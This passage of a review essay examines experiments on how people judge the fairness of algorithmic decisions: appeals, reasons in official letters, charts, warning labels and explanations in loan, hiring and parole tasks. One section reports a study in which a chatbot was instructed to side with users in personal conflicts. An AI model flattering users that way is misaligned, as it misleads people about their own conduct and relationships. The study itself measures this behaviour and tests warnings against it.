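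The psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues described a *frustration effect*, in which people who have had a say resent a bad outcome more than people who had no say. Fox cites an argument that employees may react this way when management obviously controls the consultation, but that the effect is generally absent in legal settings, where the decision-makers appear neutral. If so, frustration protects people only when they can see that the procedure is a sham. A rejected job applicant who types an objection into a web form cannot tell whether anyone reads it. Even people who know that their say will not change the decision are not always frustrated, since the students in the 1990 experiment knew that the schedule was final and still preferred being asked.

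### Explanations, oversight and appeals

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, applied these ideas to an automated loan decision. Each of their 267 participants read about Kim, a customer whose application a bank had rejected, and the researchers varied four features of the story at random:

- whether the bank explained how much each piece of information had counted and what would have changed the result;
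- whether an employee checked the decisions about which the algorithm was least confident;
- whether Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide afresh;
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for 22% of the variation that the other features left unexplained. The right to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness and accounted for 14% of the corresponding variation. Human oversight had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. Earlier studies of combined human and algorithmic decisions had disagreed about whether oversight matters. The bank's oversight was also limited, because the employee stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure. Many participants (75 of 267) asked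 for more human involvement, whether or not their version of the story included oversight. The purpose of the loan did not change the effects of the other features.

A right to appeal improves a procedure, so participants were right to rate procedures that had one as fairer. They were less discerning about the kind of appeal, since sending the case back to the same system raised perceived procedural fairness about as much as a fresh decision by a new person. They did, however, rate the human review as more ethical.

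The answers to individual questions suggest that the appeal did not simply placate participants, who mainly credited it with making mistakes correctable. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of Kim's chance to express views was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome stayed below −1 in every condition. However, participants were judging a stranger's case, and Kim might have felt differently after a sympathetic hearing, as the students in 1990 did.

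In an exploratory analysis, Yurrita and colleagues found that people who saw an explanation were also more likely to think that the bank applied its procedure consistently. The explanation covered only Kim's application, so it gave them little evidence about how the bank treated other customers. They may have assumed that a bank which states the weight of each factor uses the same weights for everyone. That would often be true of a single automated model, but they could not check whether it was true here.

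### Reasons for public decisions

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports a much larger experiment with 4,250 people in Germany, recruited to match the adult population in age, gender and education. Everyone read about three decisions by public authorities, on an asylum seeker's request to move to another reception centre, a mother's application for a bilingual daycare place and a student's application for a master's degree. Each participant saw one of five kinds of letter, which either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

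The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average compared with a letter that gave no reason. The examples come from the daycare letter.

| What the letter added | Example | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference to the rules | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | Places depend on capacity, distance and starting date | +0.34 | +0.48 |
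| The criteria and what would have changed the result | Centres further away might have had a place | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria and the cause of the result | The chosen centres had no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case had more than twice the effect of general ones in most of these comparisons. They also reduced the advantage of human over automated decisions from about half a point or more to about 0.2 points. It generally made no difference whether the letter gave the cause of the result or described what would have changed it, but in the daycare case people preferred to be given the cause.

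Much of this is a sensible response to information. If the centres really were full, the refusal is easier to justify, and a reader who learns this should think better of it. The reference to applicable regulations adds little information, because public authorities have to follow them anyway, yet it still raised ratings by at least 0.3 points. In the university case with a human decision-maker, it raised ratings as much as the individual reasons did and more than a statement of the criteria. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the university criteria may have been too long, though their design cannot confirm this.

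Participants could not check the reasons, and no letter gave a false or discriminatory one. The experiment therefore shows that giving reasons makes decisions seem fairer, but not that it helps people recognize unfair ones. Ratings of the decision and of the treatment had a correlation of 0.88, so participants may not have separated the two questions. German administrative law does not always require authorities to give reasons for automated decisions, although individual reasons raised ratings most for these decisions.

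### When the decision goes your way

The participants in these two experiments had nothing to gain or lose. Yurrita and colleagues invented Kim partly for this reason, because people's own results strongly affect their opinion of a system. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* measured this effect with 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about an algorithm that would decide which workers received a "Master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Some saw a table of error rates that were nearly equal across groups. Others saw error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, and 0.7% for white workers and 6.4% for Asian workers. The researchers then told all participants whether they had passed, a result they had assigned at random.

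Failing lowered fairness ratings by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while the table showing bias lowered them by 0.40. By these estimates, people who passed would give the biased algorithm a rating about 0.6 points higher than people who failed would give the unbiased one. A capable worker who fails has some reason to suspect the algorithm of making mistakes, but failing also lowered the ratings of people who had expected to fail, so surprise at a wrong result cannot be the whole explanation. One person's result is also very weak evidence of error rates across groups, which the table already showed.

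The comparison is limited because passing and failing are opposite extremes, whereas the table showed one particular degree of bias. A starker table might have had a larger effect. Participants' reactions to the table also depended on what else they had read. Bias lowered ratings by about one point more when an outside company had built the algorithm than when the organisation's own computer scientists had, although the error rates were identical. Publishing details of how the algorithm worked did not raise ratings on average, but it widened the gap between the biased and unbiased algorithms by about half a point, as useful transparency should. That widening only just reached statistical significance, in an analysis that tested many combinations.

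Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, compared the effects of outcome and transparency. They told each of 929 people in Germany that an AI system would divide up work tasks, working-time models, garden plots and kindergarten places among them and 40 other participants, who did not exist. Each person entered preferences, then received the desired option in two of the four cases and an alternative in the other two. Before the result, one group saw no explanation, another saw a short list of the factors, and a third saw a technical description with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

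Getting the desired option was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness. The researchers report their evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without it. The Bayes factor for the effect of the outcome on procedural fairness was above 10<sup>153</sup>, even though the system followed the same procedure whether people got what they wanted or not. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the effect's size, and with more than 3,700 ratings almost any consistent difference will produce strong evidence. For transparency, the evidence strongly favoured no overall effect. Explanations also did not help more after a disappointing result, although Esch and colleagues had predicted that they would and a review of 45 studies of human decisions would suggest the same.

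Reasons had a larger effect in the German letters, where they raised ratings by up to 1.2 points, but the explanations were different. The participants in the allocation experiment learned which factors the AI considered, but not why they personally had missed out on a garden plot. The most similar German letter stated only the general criteria, and it also had a modest effect. These participants also had a personal interest in the result, which may have weakened the effect of the explanations.

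The experiments on algorithms also seem to reverse the finding from the courts, where the procedure mattered more than the award. MacCoun warns against comparing the importance of process and outcome in this way, because the result depends on how well researchers measure each one, how much it varies and how noticeable it is. The court litigants had sat through a hearing, while people who deal with an algorithm usually see a few lines of text and a result. Fox cites a study in which people who didn't know how an organisation made its decisions judged its fairness by the outcomes. People may judge algorithms the same way. Researchers could test this by letting people watch more of the process, including how the system handled other cases, and checking whether their own result then mattered less to their judgments of fairness.

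## Charts, wording and warning labels

Data on how a system treats other people can help someone judge its fairness. A designer can present the same data as dots, bars or sentences, with or without a warning. Several experiments have tested whether this choice affects what people think of a system or how they use it.

### Scatterplots and text summaries

For *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (2021), van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues asked people which inputs algorithms should use to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or a borrower would repay a loan. Each scenario included demographic inputs (age, with data for different sexes, races or regions), task-related inputs (the number of past convictions, or the size of the loan) and an irrelevant input that attentive people should reject, such as a borrower's weight. Participants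 voted to include or exclude each input and rated how fair it would be to include it, from 0 to 100%.

The researchers recruited 80 Americans online and excluded five who failed both comprehension questions. Of the remaining 75, some saw the data as scatterplots and others as text that summarised it in three categories. For about half of each group, the display also separated the people in the data by whether they had actually reoffended or repaid.

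Participants who read text were more likely than those who saw scatterplots to vote for including task-related inputs, and less likely to vote for demographic ones. According to the paper's regression coefficients, in the lending scenario text roughly doubled the odds that a participant would include the loan amount and more than halved the odds for age. Participants who saw scatterplots were about as willing to include the borrower's age as the loan amount, while among those who read text, the odds of a vote for the loan amount were at least three times the odds for age. In the reoffending scenario, text had almost no effect on votes for age, though the difference between the two scenarios was not statistically significant. Showing the real outcomes made people less willing to include inputs in the reoffending scenario but had no clear effect in the lending one.

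Van Berkel and colleagues suggest that scatterplots show differences between groups more clearly and so make people warier, but in the votes on age, scatterplots made people less wary. Some participants may have found the dots hard to read. Those who saw scatterplots split by outcome were the least confident in their decisions, and one described the graphs as "incredibly difficult for me to decipher". The two displays also differed in content, since a three-part summary leaves out most of what a scatterplot contains. The votes also cannot show which display led to better judgments, because there was no right answer about age. The lending data contained no ages, so the researchers had made them up by rescaling incomes.

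The researchers write in the abstract and conclusion that the display changed perceived fairness, but they tested its effect only on the votes. They compared the fairness ratings only with participants' votes, education, graph literacy and gender. The ratings followed the votes closely, averaging 77% for inputs that people included and 25% for inputs that they excluded, so the display may well have affected both. But text raised votes to include some inputs and lowered them for others, and these shifts could largely cancel out in an average rating.

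### Text and bar charts

*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) recorded people's choices instead of their opinions. Participants saw two investment models' past returns for men and for women, and picked one model to invest with. For example, the fair model might have returned 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women. The biased model always had the higher average return. The money was imaginary, and participants earned the same whatever they chose.

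| Experiment | People analysed | Display | Chose the fair model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,326 | Text | 49.8% |
| 1 | | Bar chart | 34.8% |
| 2 | 410 | Text, in eight phrasings | 41.0% |
| 2 | | Bar chart, in four styles | 42.7% |
| 3 | 209 | Bar chart without a warning | 38.0% |
| 3 | | Bar chart with a warning on the biased model | 54.2% |
| 3 | | Bar chart with a warning on the fair model | 25.4% |

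In Experiment 1, each person made 48 choices and saw either text or bars throughout. The researchers attribute the 15-point gap to printed numbers making it easy to work out the difference between men's and women's returns, while bars draw attention to the largest value. In their written reasons, people who saw bars were more likely to say they had picked whichever model paid their own gender more, which gives this explanation some support.

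The regression described in the paper treats each person's 48 choices as independent, so it overstates the strength of the evidence. The 15-point gap is still too large to be chance. It would be about five standard errors even if everyone had made the same choice all 48 times, so that each person counted as a single observation.

Experiment 2 tested whether this result held for other phrasings and chart styles, including bars in blue and pink. Choices were mostly similar across versions of the text and across versions of the chart, but text lost its advantage over bars, which came out 1.8 points ahead. The paper reports this gap as highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test does not support that. The researchers drew 100 random resamples of their data and analysed them as if they were new observations, which turned 410 people into 9,600 data points. With about 205 people in each group,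 a gap of 1.8 points could reach two standard errors only if individuals hardly differed in how often they chose the fair model, but women chose it 47% of the time and men 37%. Experiment 2 is best read as finding no difference between text and bars.

Gaba and colleagues say that the two experiments do not contradict each other because they cannot validly be compared. Experiment 1 used models ranging from slightly to severely biased, while Experiment 2 used only two degrees of bias. This is a good reason not to compare the overall percentages, since any average depends on the mix of cases. In Experiment 2, 58% chose the fair model when the alternative was severely biased, and 26% did when it was mildly biased.

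The use of only two degrees of bias in Experiment 2 is a weaker reason for dismissing the change in the gap between text and bars. If text helped at every degree of bias, it would also have helped at those two. The researchers' argument works only if the advantage of text depends on how biased the model is, and in that case they can't claim as a general finding that text makes people choose more fairly. They took the two degrees from the range in Experiment 1, so they could have compared text and bars there for those cases alone, but they don't do so in their discussion. They had also introduced Experiment 2 as "a fairer comparison" between the two formats. When they discuss Experiment 3, which used the same two degrees of bias, they compare its results with the text condition in Experiment 1, although their own argument rules out that comparison.

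### A warning that contradicts the chart

Each participant in Experiment 3 saw three versions of the bar charts in random order. One had no warning, and the other two had the words "This robot is unfair to a specific gender" above either the biased model or the fair one. The warning raised the share of people choosing the fair model by 16 percentage points when it appeared above the biased model, and lowered it by 13 when it appeared above the fair model.

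This is the clearest case in these studies of a label overriding visible data. The charts, models and participants were the same in all three conditions, and anyone could check the warning against the chart, where the fair model had two bars of equal height. Yet people moved away from whichever model carried the warning. It can't have worked only by helping people notice a real gap, because it also put them off the model without one. Nor can it have worked only by reminding people to care about fairness, because that would have sent them towards the fair model wherever the warning appeared. Averaged over the true and false warnings, 39.8% chose the fair model, almost the same as the 38.0% who did so with no warning.

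Some participants may have had a reason to believe the false warning. The chart showed only past returns, and the wording left open the possibility that the warning came from someone who knew more, for instance about how the model would behave in future. That possibility would justify some caution about the fair model, but hardly a preference for a competitor whose unequal treatment was visible on the screen.

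Investment choices also differ from fairness ratings, because people can disapprove of a model they know is biased and still pick it for the higher return, or pick the fair model out of self-interest. In Experiment 1, when people invested for themselves, 17% of men and 26% of women chose the fair model if the bias favoured their own gender, compared with 50% of men and 69% of women if the bias went against it.

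Self-interest also complicates the finding that people avoided severely biased models. The mildly biased model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, so both did better with it than with the fair model's 50%. The severely biased model returned 35% and 85%. A participant who cared only about their own return would never choose the fair model over the mildly biased one, but would choose it over the severely biased one half the time, when their own gender was due the 35%. The effect of the false warning is harder to explain by self-interest, because the warning changed nobody's returns. It must have changed what people believed about the fair model or how comfortable they felt choosing it, but it is unclear which, because nobody asked participants how fair they thought the models were.

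Warnings may have less effect when people are not choosing between systems. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this could harm their relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

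The title claims more than the data support. The warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not far below some of the effects on trust. The confidence intervals extend to about 0.2, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so a modest benefit remains possible. Still, the contrast with the investment study makes sense, because an investor can act on a warning by picking the other model. Someone warned that a chatbot flatters its users has no second opinion to turn to and must still work out how much of its praise to discount.

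Even the name of a system can work as a label. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) compared ten terms from earlier experiments, including "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In two studies, with 397 and 622 people, the term affected how complex a system seemed and how people evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Participants in experiments on automated decisions often learn little else about the system, so they have to rely on the name. In the investment study, by contrast, participants could see the actual returns, and most changes of phrasing made little difference.

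### Charts that reveal or hide a bias

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the investment study, asked people directly whether a loan model was biased. Participants saw the model's decisions in seven scenarios, with charts of the inputs behind each decision. One scenario compared a man and a woman who were alike in every other input. In one experiment, all participants saw the same biased model, but some had a stripped-down chart and others had a busier one, with extra graphs that appeared when they moved the mouse over an input. The busier chart lowered perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20, while people's understanding of the decisions hardly changed.

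Another experiment kept the chart style the same but replaced the biased model with one that approved men and women, and younger and older applicants, at similar rates. Perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44. Making the chart busier therefore reduced perceived bias almost as much as making the model fairer. The pop-up graphs showed how the model's output would change if a single input, such as the applicant's sex, were different. They gave no evidence that the model was fair and, if anything, gave more evidence of bias.

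The researchers did not show the fair model with the stripped-down and busier charts, so it is unclear whether the busier chart made the bias harder to see (a loss of sensitivity) or makes any model look better (a change in response bias). The size of the effect is also uncertain. About 75 people saw each version, too few for a difference of 0.20 or 0.27 standard deviations to reach the paper's p < 0.001 if the tests counted each person once, so they probably treated each person's seven sets of answers as independent.

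A well-designed chart can help people find a bias that they do not understand. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing four fairness measures for an invented job-matching system. Each person chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and had to name the group that the system disadvantaged most. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and only four named the wrong group.

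Participants did much worse on a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked, with a median score of 43% after using it. The time they spent on the task predicted whether they found the disadvantaged group, but their test scores did not. People who had said beforehand that they were familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better, but scored little higher on the test.

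These results make sense because the dashboard combined the four measures into one overall score for each group and used traffic-light colours, so participants could succeed by looking for the lowest score. This is useful if the score captures the right kind of unfairness. But participants could also change the scores by adjusting how much each measure counted, and doing that sensibly would have required knowing what the measures meant. The study had no comparison group with a plainer display, so it does not show how much the dashboard helped.

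### Knowing why groups differ

The same gap between groups can look fair or unfair depending on what else people know. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, described a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one scenario, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems, trained on both groups:

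- 88% accuracy for both races;
- 83% accuracy for both races;
- 88% accuracy for Race A and 78% for Race B.

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred final systems with equal accuracy. When they had no information about separate models, they preferred the system with the higher accuracy for both races. But when the separate models differed by 10 points, the unequal system got the highest average rating. It was rated significantly higher than the system with the midpoint accuracy for both races, and usually somewhat higher than the one with high accuracy for both, although the evidence for the latter was weaker.

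The preference for the unequal system is strange because a system with 88% accuracy for both races is just as good for Race A and better for Race B. Tong and colleagues suggest that people used the separate models as a reference point and judged the final system by how far it departed from them. Participants may also have suspected a flaw in a system that did so much better for Race B than a model trained on that group alone.

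Participants considered the causes of the accuracy gap. When Race A had both higher accuracy and three or 20 times as much training data as Race B, they had no clear preference among the three systems, perhaps because a lack of data could explain the lower accuracy for Race B. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, they mostly rated the unequal system as significantly fairer, as if they had concluded that cancer was harder to detect in Race A.

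These are mainly responses to different facts, not to presentation. But a company can choose whether to publish those facts. Figures for separate models could make an unequal system look fairer, even if the gap between those models came from poor data about one group. The experiment is also weak evidence about the general public, because the researchers recruited through a university computer science department, student residences and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning in the top three points of a seven-point scale. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others for rushing, inconsistent answers or near-identical ratings throughout. The last rule may have removed people who saw little difference between the systems.

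### Fairness charts and parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chart of an AI system's bias would change people's decisions. The researchers asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to people with criminal records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI system's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the system was against an ethnic group. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts, balancing the recommendations so that they did not predict who would reoffend and generating the levels of bias at random.

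The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. They ignored the direction of each gap so that opposite biases in different people would not cancel out. The gaps were smallest with the chart, and the researchers concluded that fairness explanations made decisions fairer. Gaps in the rate of denying parole also fell. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

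However, participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart, and chance tends to produce larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. The last row of the table shows the average gap to expect from a judge who treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time.

| Gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16 decisions) | With AI and chart (32 decisions) |
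|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected by chance from an unbiased judge | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

Chance alone could therefore explain the whole decline. Daish and colleagues knew the numbers were unequal and concluded from a simulation, run before the study, that the design would not affect their results. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The experiment provides little evidence that the chart made decisions fairer, though it does not rule it out.

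The researchers also tested whether the chart reduced *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They measured how often participants agreed with the recommendations, whether or not these were correct. Agreement was 58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.305). This comparison is less vulnerable to the unequal numbers, because an average rate of agreement does not shrink as people make more decisions. But it combines charts that showed high bias with charts that showed low bias. People who used the charts sensibly would have relied on the AI less when the chart showed high bias, and perhaps more when it showed low bias. The paper does not report agreement separately for the two kinds of chart.

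Participants correctly identified the amount of bias shown in a chart 65% of the time and the affected group 60% of the time. They found the version with the chart harder to use, giving it 65 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 73 for the recommendation alone and 76 for deciding unaided. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in every condition could show whether the chart is useful enough to justify the added difficulty.

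## Explanations that show which factors a model used

An explanation of a single decision often lists the inputs behind it, such as an applicant's work experience. Many developers hope that people can use these lists to catch unfair decisions. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) describes explanations as a way for people to "identify and address fairness and other issues". Its experiment on criminal justice and later experiments on recruitment and lending tested whether people can do this.

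### Four types of explanation

Dodge and colleagues compared four types of explanation, which *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* had tested on invented cases. The table shows what each might look like for the rejected job applicant.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Work experience +++++, relevant degree ++, career break −−− |
| Training-data percentages | The company rejected 80% of past applicants with two years' experience |
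| Similar cases | The company rejected 13 of the 22 past applicants with an identical profile |
| What would change the result | With five years' experience, you would have got an interview |

Feature weights and training-data percentages are *global* explanations, which describe the model or its data as a whole, so every rejected applicant sees the same list. Similar cases and "what if" statements are *local* explanations, which concern one applicant's result. Designers can also make feature weights local by combining them with the applicant's own details. A bar or coloured highlight for each input then shows how much it affected that applicant's result.

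A "what if" statement can show that an applicant's gender decided the result, whereas a reader would have to work this out from a list of weights. Similar cases show what happened to other people, but not how the model reached its answer. None of the four types of explanation shows how often the model approves people in each group or makes mistakes about them, so none gives direct evidence on demographic parity or error-rate parity.

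### Predictions that turn on race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting crime, often overestimated the risk that Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Dodge and colleagues used data from the county to train a simple model twice, once on the raw data and once on data they had adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment changed the model's weight for Black defendants from 0.177 to −0.036, where zero means race has no effect, and left its accuracy at about 67%.

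Each of 160 American crowdworkers saw one version of the model with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how fairly the model had made its prediction for each of six defendants. For two of the six, changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the raw-data model's prediction. The experiment therefore tested how both the explanations and the predictions themselves affected fairness ratings.

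People rated the corrected model as fairer than the raw-data model (p = 0.03), and they rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others (p < 0.001). Local explanations exposed the race-dependent cases better than global explanations did. The "what if" type seemed to work best, probably because it stated outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. The overall evidence that the four explanation types differed in how well they exposed these cases was weaker (p = 0.07).

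The effect of the "what if" explanation depended on people's opinions about using race to predict crime. Among those who thought it unfair, the explanation markedly lowered ratings of the race-dependent predictions. But the 33.1% of participants who thought using race was fair or had no view rated the raw-data model no lower than the corrected one. They may have understood that the predictions depended on race but applied a different standard of fairness.

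This finding about opinions is tentative. The researchers reached it by dropping terms from a complicated statistical model, and they had only about 20 people for each combination of AI model and explanation. They also describe people's views on using race as "prior" positions, although they asked about them after the ratings. Reading that a defendant's race had changed the prediction might have made some people think worse of using race.

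The raw-data model's average confidence in the race-dependent cases was also only 52%, so some participants may have objected to the model's uncertainty and not to the role of race. A comparison with equally uncertain cases that did not depend on race would separate these explanations.

Weak evidence bothered people whose explanation showed similar cases. One objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, most of the identical people had done the opposite of what the model predicted. Participants rated this type of explanation as somewhat less fair than the global types, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, presentation partly caused it, since the model made its predictions in the same way whichever explanation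 people read.

### Gendered words and job-related words

People who notice an unfair factor might still be unable to correct the decisions it affects. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), using a task from online recruitment. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Participants received recommendations from an AI system and earned a small bonus for every correct answer.

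The researchers trained two models. One used only 543 words typical of the two jobs, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used only 214 words that help to predict gender, including pronouns and "husband", but also "dance" and "engineering". They then picked 14 biographies on which the models agreed. One group of participants saw the job-related words highlighted, another saw the gendered words highlighted, and a third saw no highlights. All three groups received the same recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The wrong ones followed stereotypes: they labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

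| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct answers | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men in the share of professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Above 19.3 points | 9.7 points |

The two models used different words, so presentation alone does not explain the one-point drop in perceived fairness. Participants rated whether the AI's procedures were free of bias and whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words. A model that relies on "husband" to identify a teacher deserves a lower rating on these questions, even if its recommendations are the same as the other model's.

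The lower rating did not help people find the mistakes. Participants overrode more recommendations when they saw gendered highlights than when they saw job-related ones. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the research, puts the difference at 4.5 percentage points, or less than one extra override per person. But they overrode more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones. The ratio of good overrides to bad ones did not improve, and the small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). In signal detection terms, the highlights changed people's readiness to override, with no sign that they helped anyone tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

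Individuals who rated the AI as less fair also tended to override it more often. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations on average, and people who gave the highest overrode 31%. Overrides therefore rose by about five percentage points for each one-point drop in fairness rating. This is close to the effect of the gendered highlights, which lowered ratings by one point and raised overrides by 4.5 percentage points. We would expect these figures to be similar if perceived unfairness led people to override. However, participants gave their ratings after finishing the task, so those who had often disagreed with the AI may have justified this by rating it as unfair. The highlights may also have affected ratings and overrides separately.

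### Why the gap between women and men narrowed

Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. Highlighting gendered words halved this gap. It also reduced the gap among teachers, where participants mistook more men than women for professors. Decisions became fairer by the standard of error-rate parity, but not more accurate.

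This result arose because people resisted stereotypes. When the AI labelled a woman a teacher and the highlights showed that it had used gendered words, people were more likely to call her a professor, whether or not she was one. They also called more men teachers. When the highlights showed job-related words such as "research", people seemed reassured and accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations, and both gaps widened.

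Resisting stereotypes narrowed the gap because the AI's mistakes on the selected biographies all followed stereotypes. If it had instead mistaken men for teachers, the same habit could have widened the gap. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have judged about 57% of the biographies correctly, roughly the same share as the participants, but would have mistaken three of the four women professors for teachers and none of the three men. Someone who tossed a coin would have been right half the time, with no gap on average. As with the loan lottery at the start, a method can treat groups equally without any insight into individual cases.

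### Whether explanations help in other tasks

Explanations improve decisions in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies of people working with AI. In one, participants tried to detect deception in text, and every explanation tested improved their decisions, even highlights placed on random words. Participants did poorly without help, so they had plenty of room to improve. The re-analysis found that how much an explanation adds to what people can already do varies greatly between tasks. This may be why the highlights in the biography experiment did not raise accuracy, since participants could read the same words without them.

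Daish and colleagues' parole experiment seems to provide evidence that explanations can improve people's judgment. Their chart of the AI system's bias also showed how much each input contributed to that bias. When participants decided alone, 45% of their parole denials were correct, meaning that the candidate did go on to reoffend. This rose to 53% with a recommendation and 63% with the chart.

The 45% is hard to reconcile with these participants' overall accuracy of about 60%. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right more than half the time overall must also have been right in more than half of their denials. The low figure could have arisen if the researchers scored people who denied nobody as getting 0% of their denials right. People would be more likely to deny nobody in eight decisions than in 32, so the apparent improvement may come from the unequal numbers of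 decisions.

### A women's college as a stand-in for gender

A list of factors is easiest to judge when it names a protected trait such as gender. Many models instead use a *proxy feature*, an input that stands in for a protected trait, as postcode can for race or length of credit history can for age. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) compared the use of protected traits and proxy features in an experiment on small loans with 350 participants in the United States.

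The researchers took real loan records and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. Some participants saw predictions from a model that used gender, and others saw predictions from a model that used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Participants judged five women and five men applying for loans. The model predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay. Some participants also saw a bar for each input, showing whether it had counted for or against the applicant.

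All participants then read that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% threshold that American guidelines use as a rule of thumb for discrimination. In the university version, some also saw a chart linking each university to women or men. Everyone then judged 10 more applicants.

The table shows changes in two measures. The fairness rating shows how strongly participants agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the AI was fair across genders. Parity is the participants' approval rate for women divided by their approval rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. Figures in brackets were not statistically significant. For the university model, "disclosure" means revealing both the bias and the link between universities and gender.

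| Comparison | Gender model: rating | Gender model: parity | University model: rating | University model: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against no explanations | −0.89 | −0.13 | (+0.11) | −0.10 |
| After disclosure against before, without explanations | (−0.29) | (+0.09) | −0.42 | (+0.06) |
| After disclosure against before, with explanations | (−0.01) | (+0.09) | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| Explanations and disclosure against neither | −1.01 | (+0.01) | −0.46 | (+0.03) |

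Explanations helped participants recognize the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used attendance at a women's college. In both cases, participants who saw explanations agreed with the biased model more than those who saw none. Explanations reduced approvals of women by 13 percentage points with the gender model and by 7 points with the college model, but did not significantly change approvals of men.

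Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. With the gender model, some people tried to ignore the gender bar but found that the other bars still pointed towards a late payment. With the university model, some treated the bars as information about the universities. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings, so this participant had mistaken the model's bias for a difference in quality. Even a participant who thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

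Disclosure helped most with the university model. Once people knew about the bias and the link to gender, those who had explanations rated the model as less fair and approved more women. Disclosing the bias without the link raised parity by 0.10, compared with 0.16 when both were disclosed. Without explanations, disclosure lowered fairness ratings but did not significantly change parity, perhaps because people could not see which predictions the university had affected.

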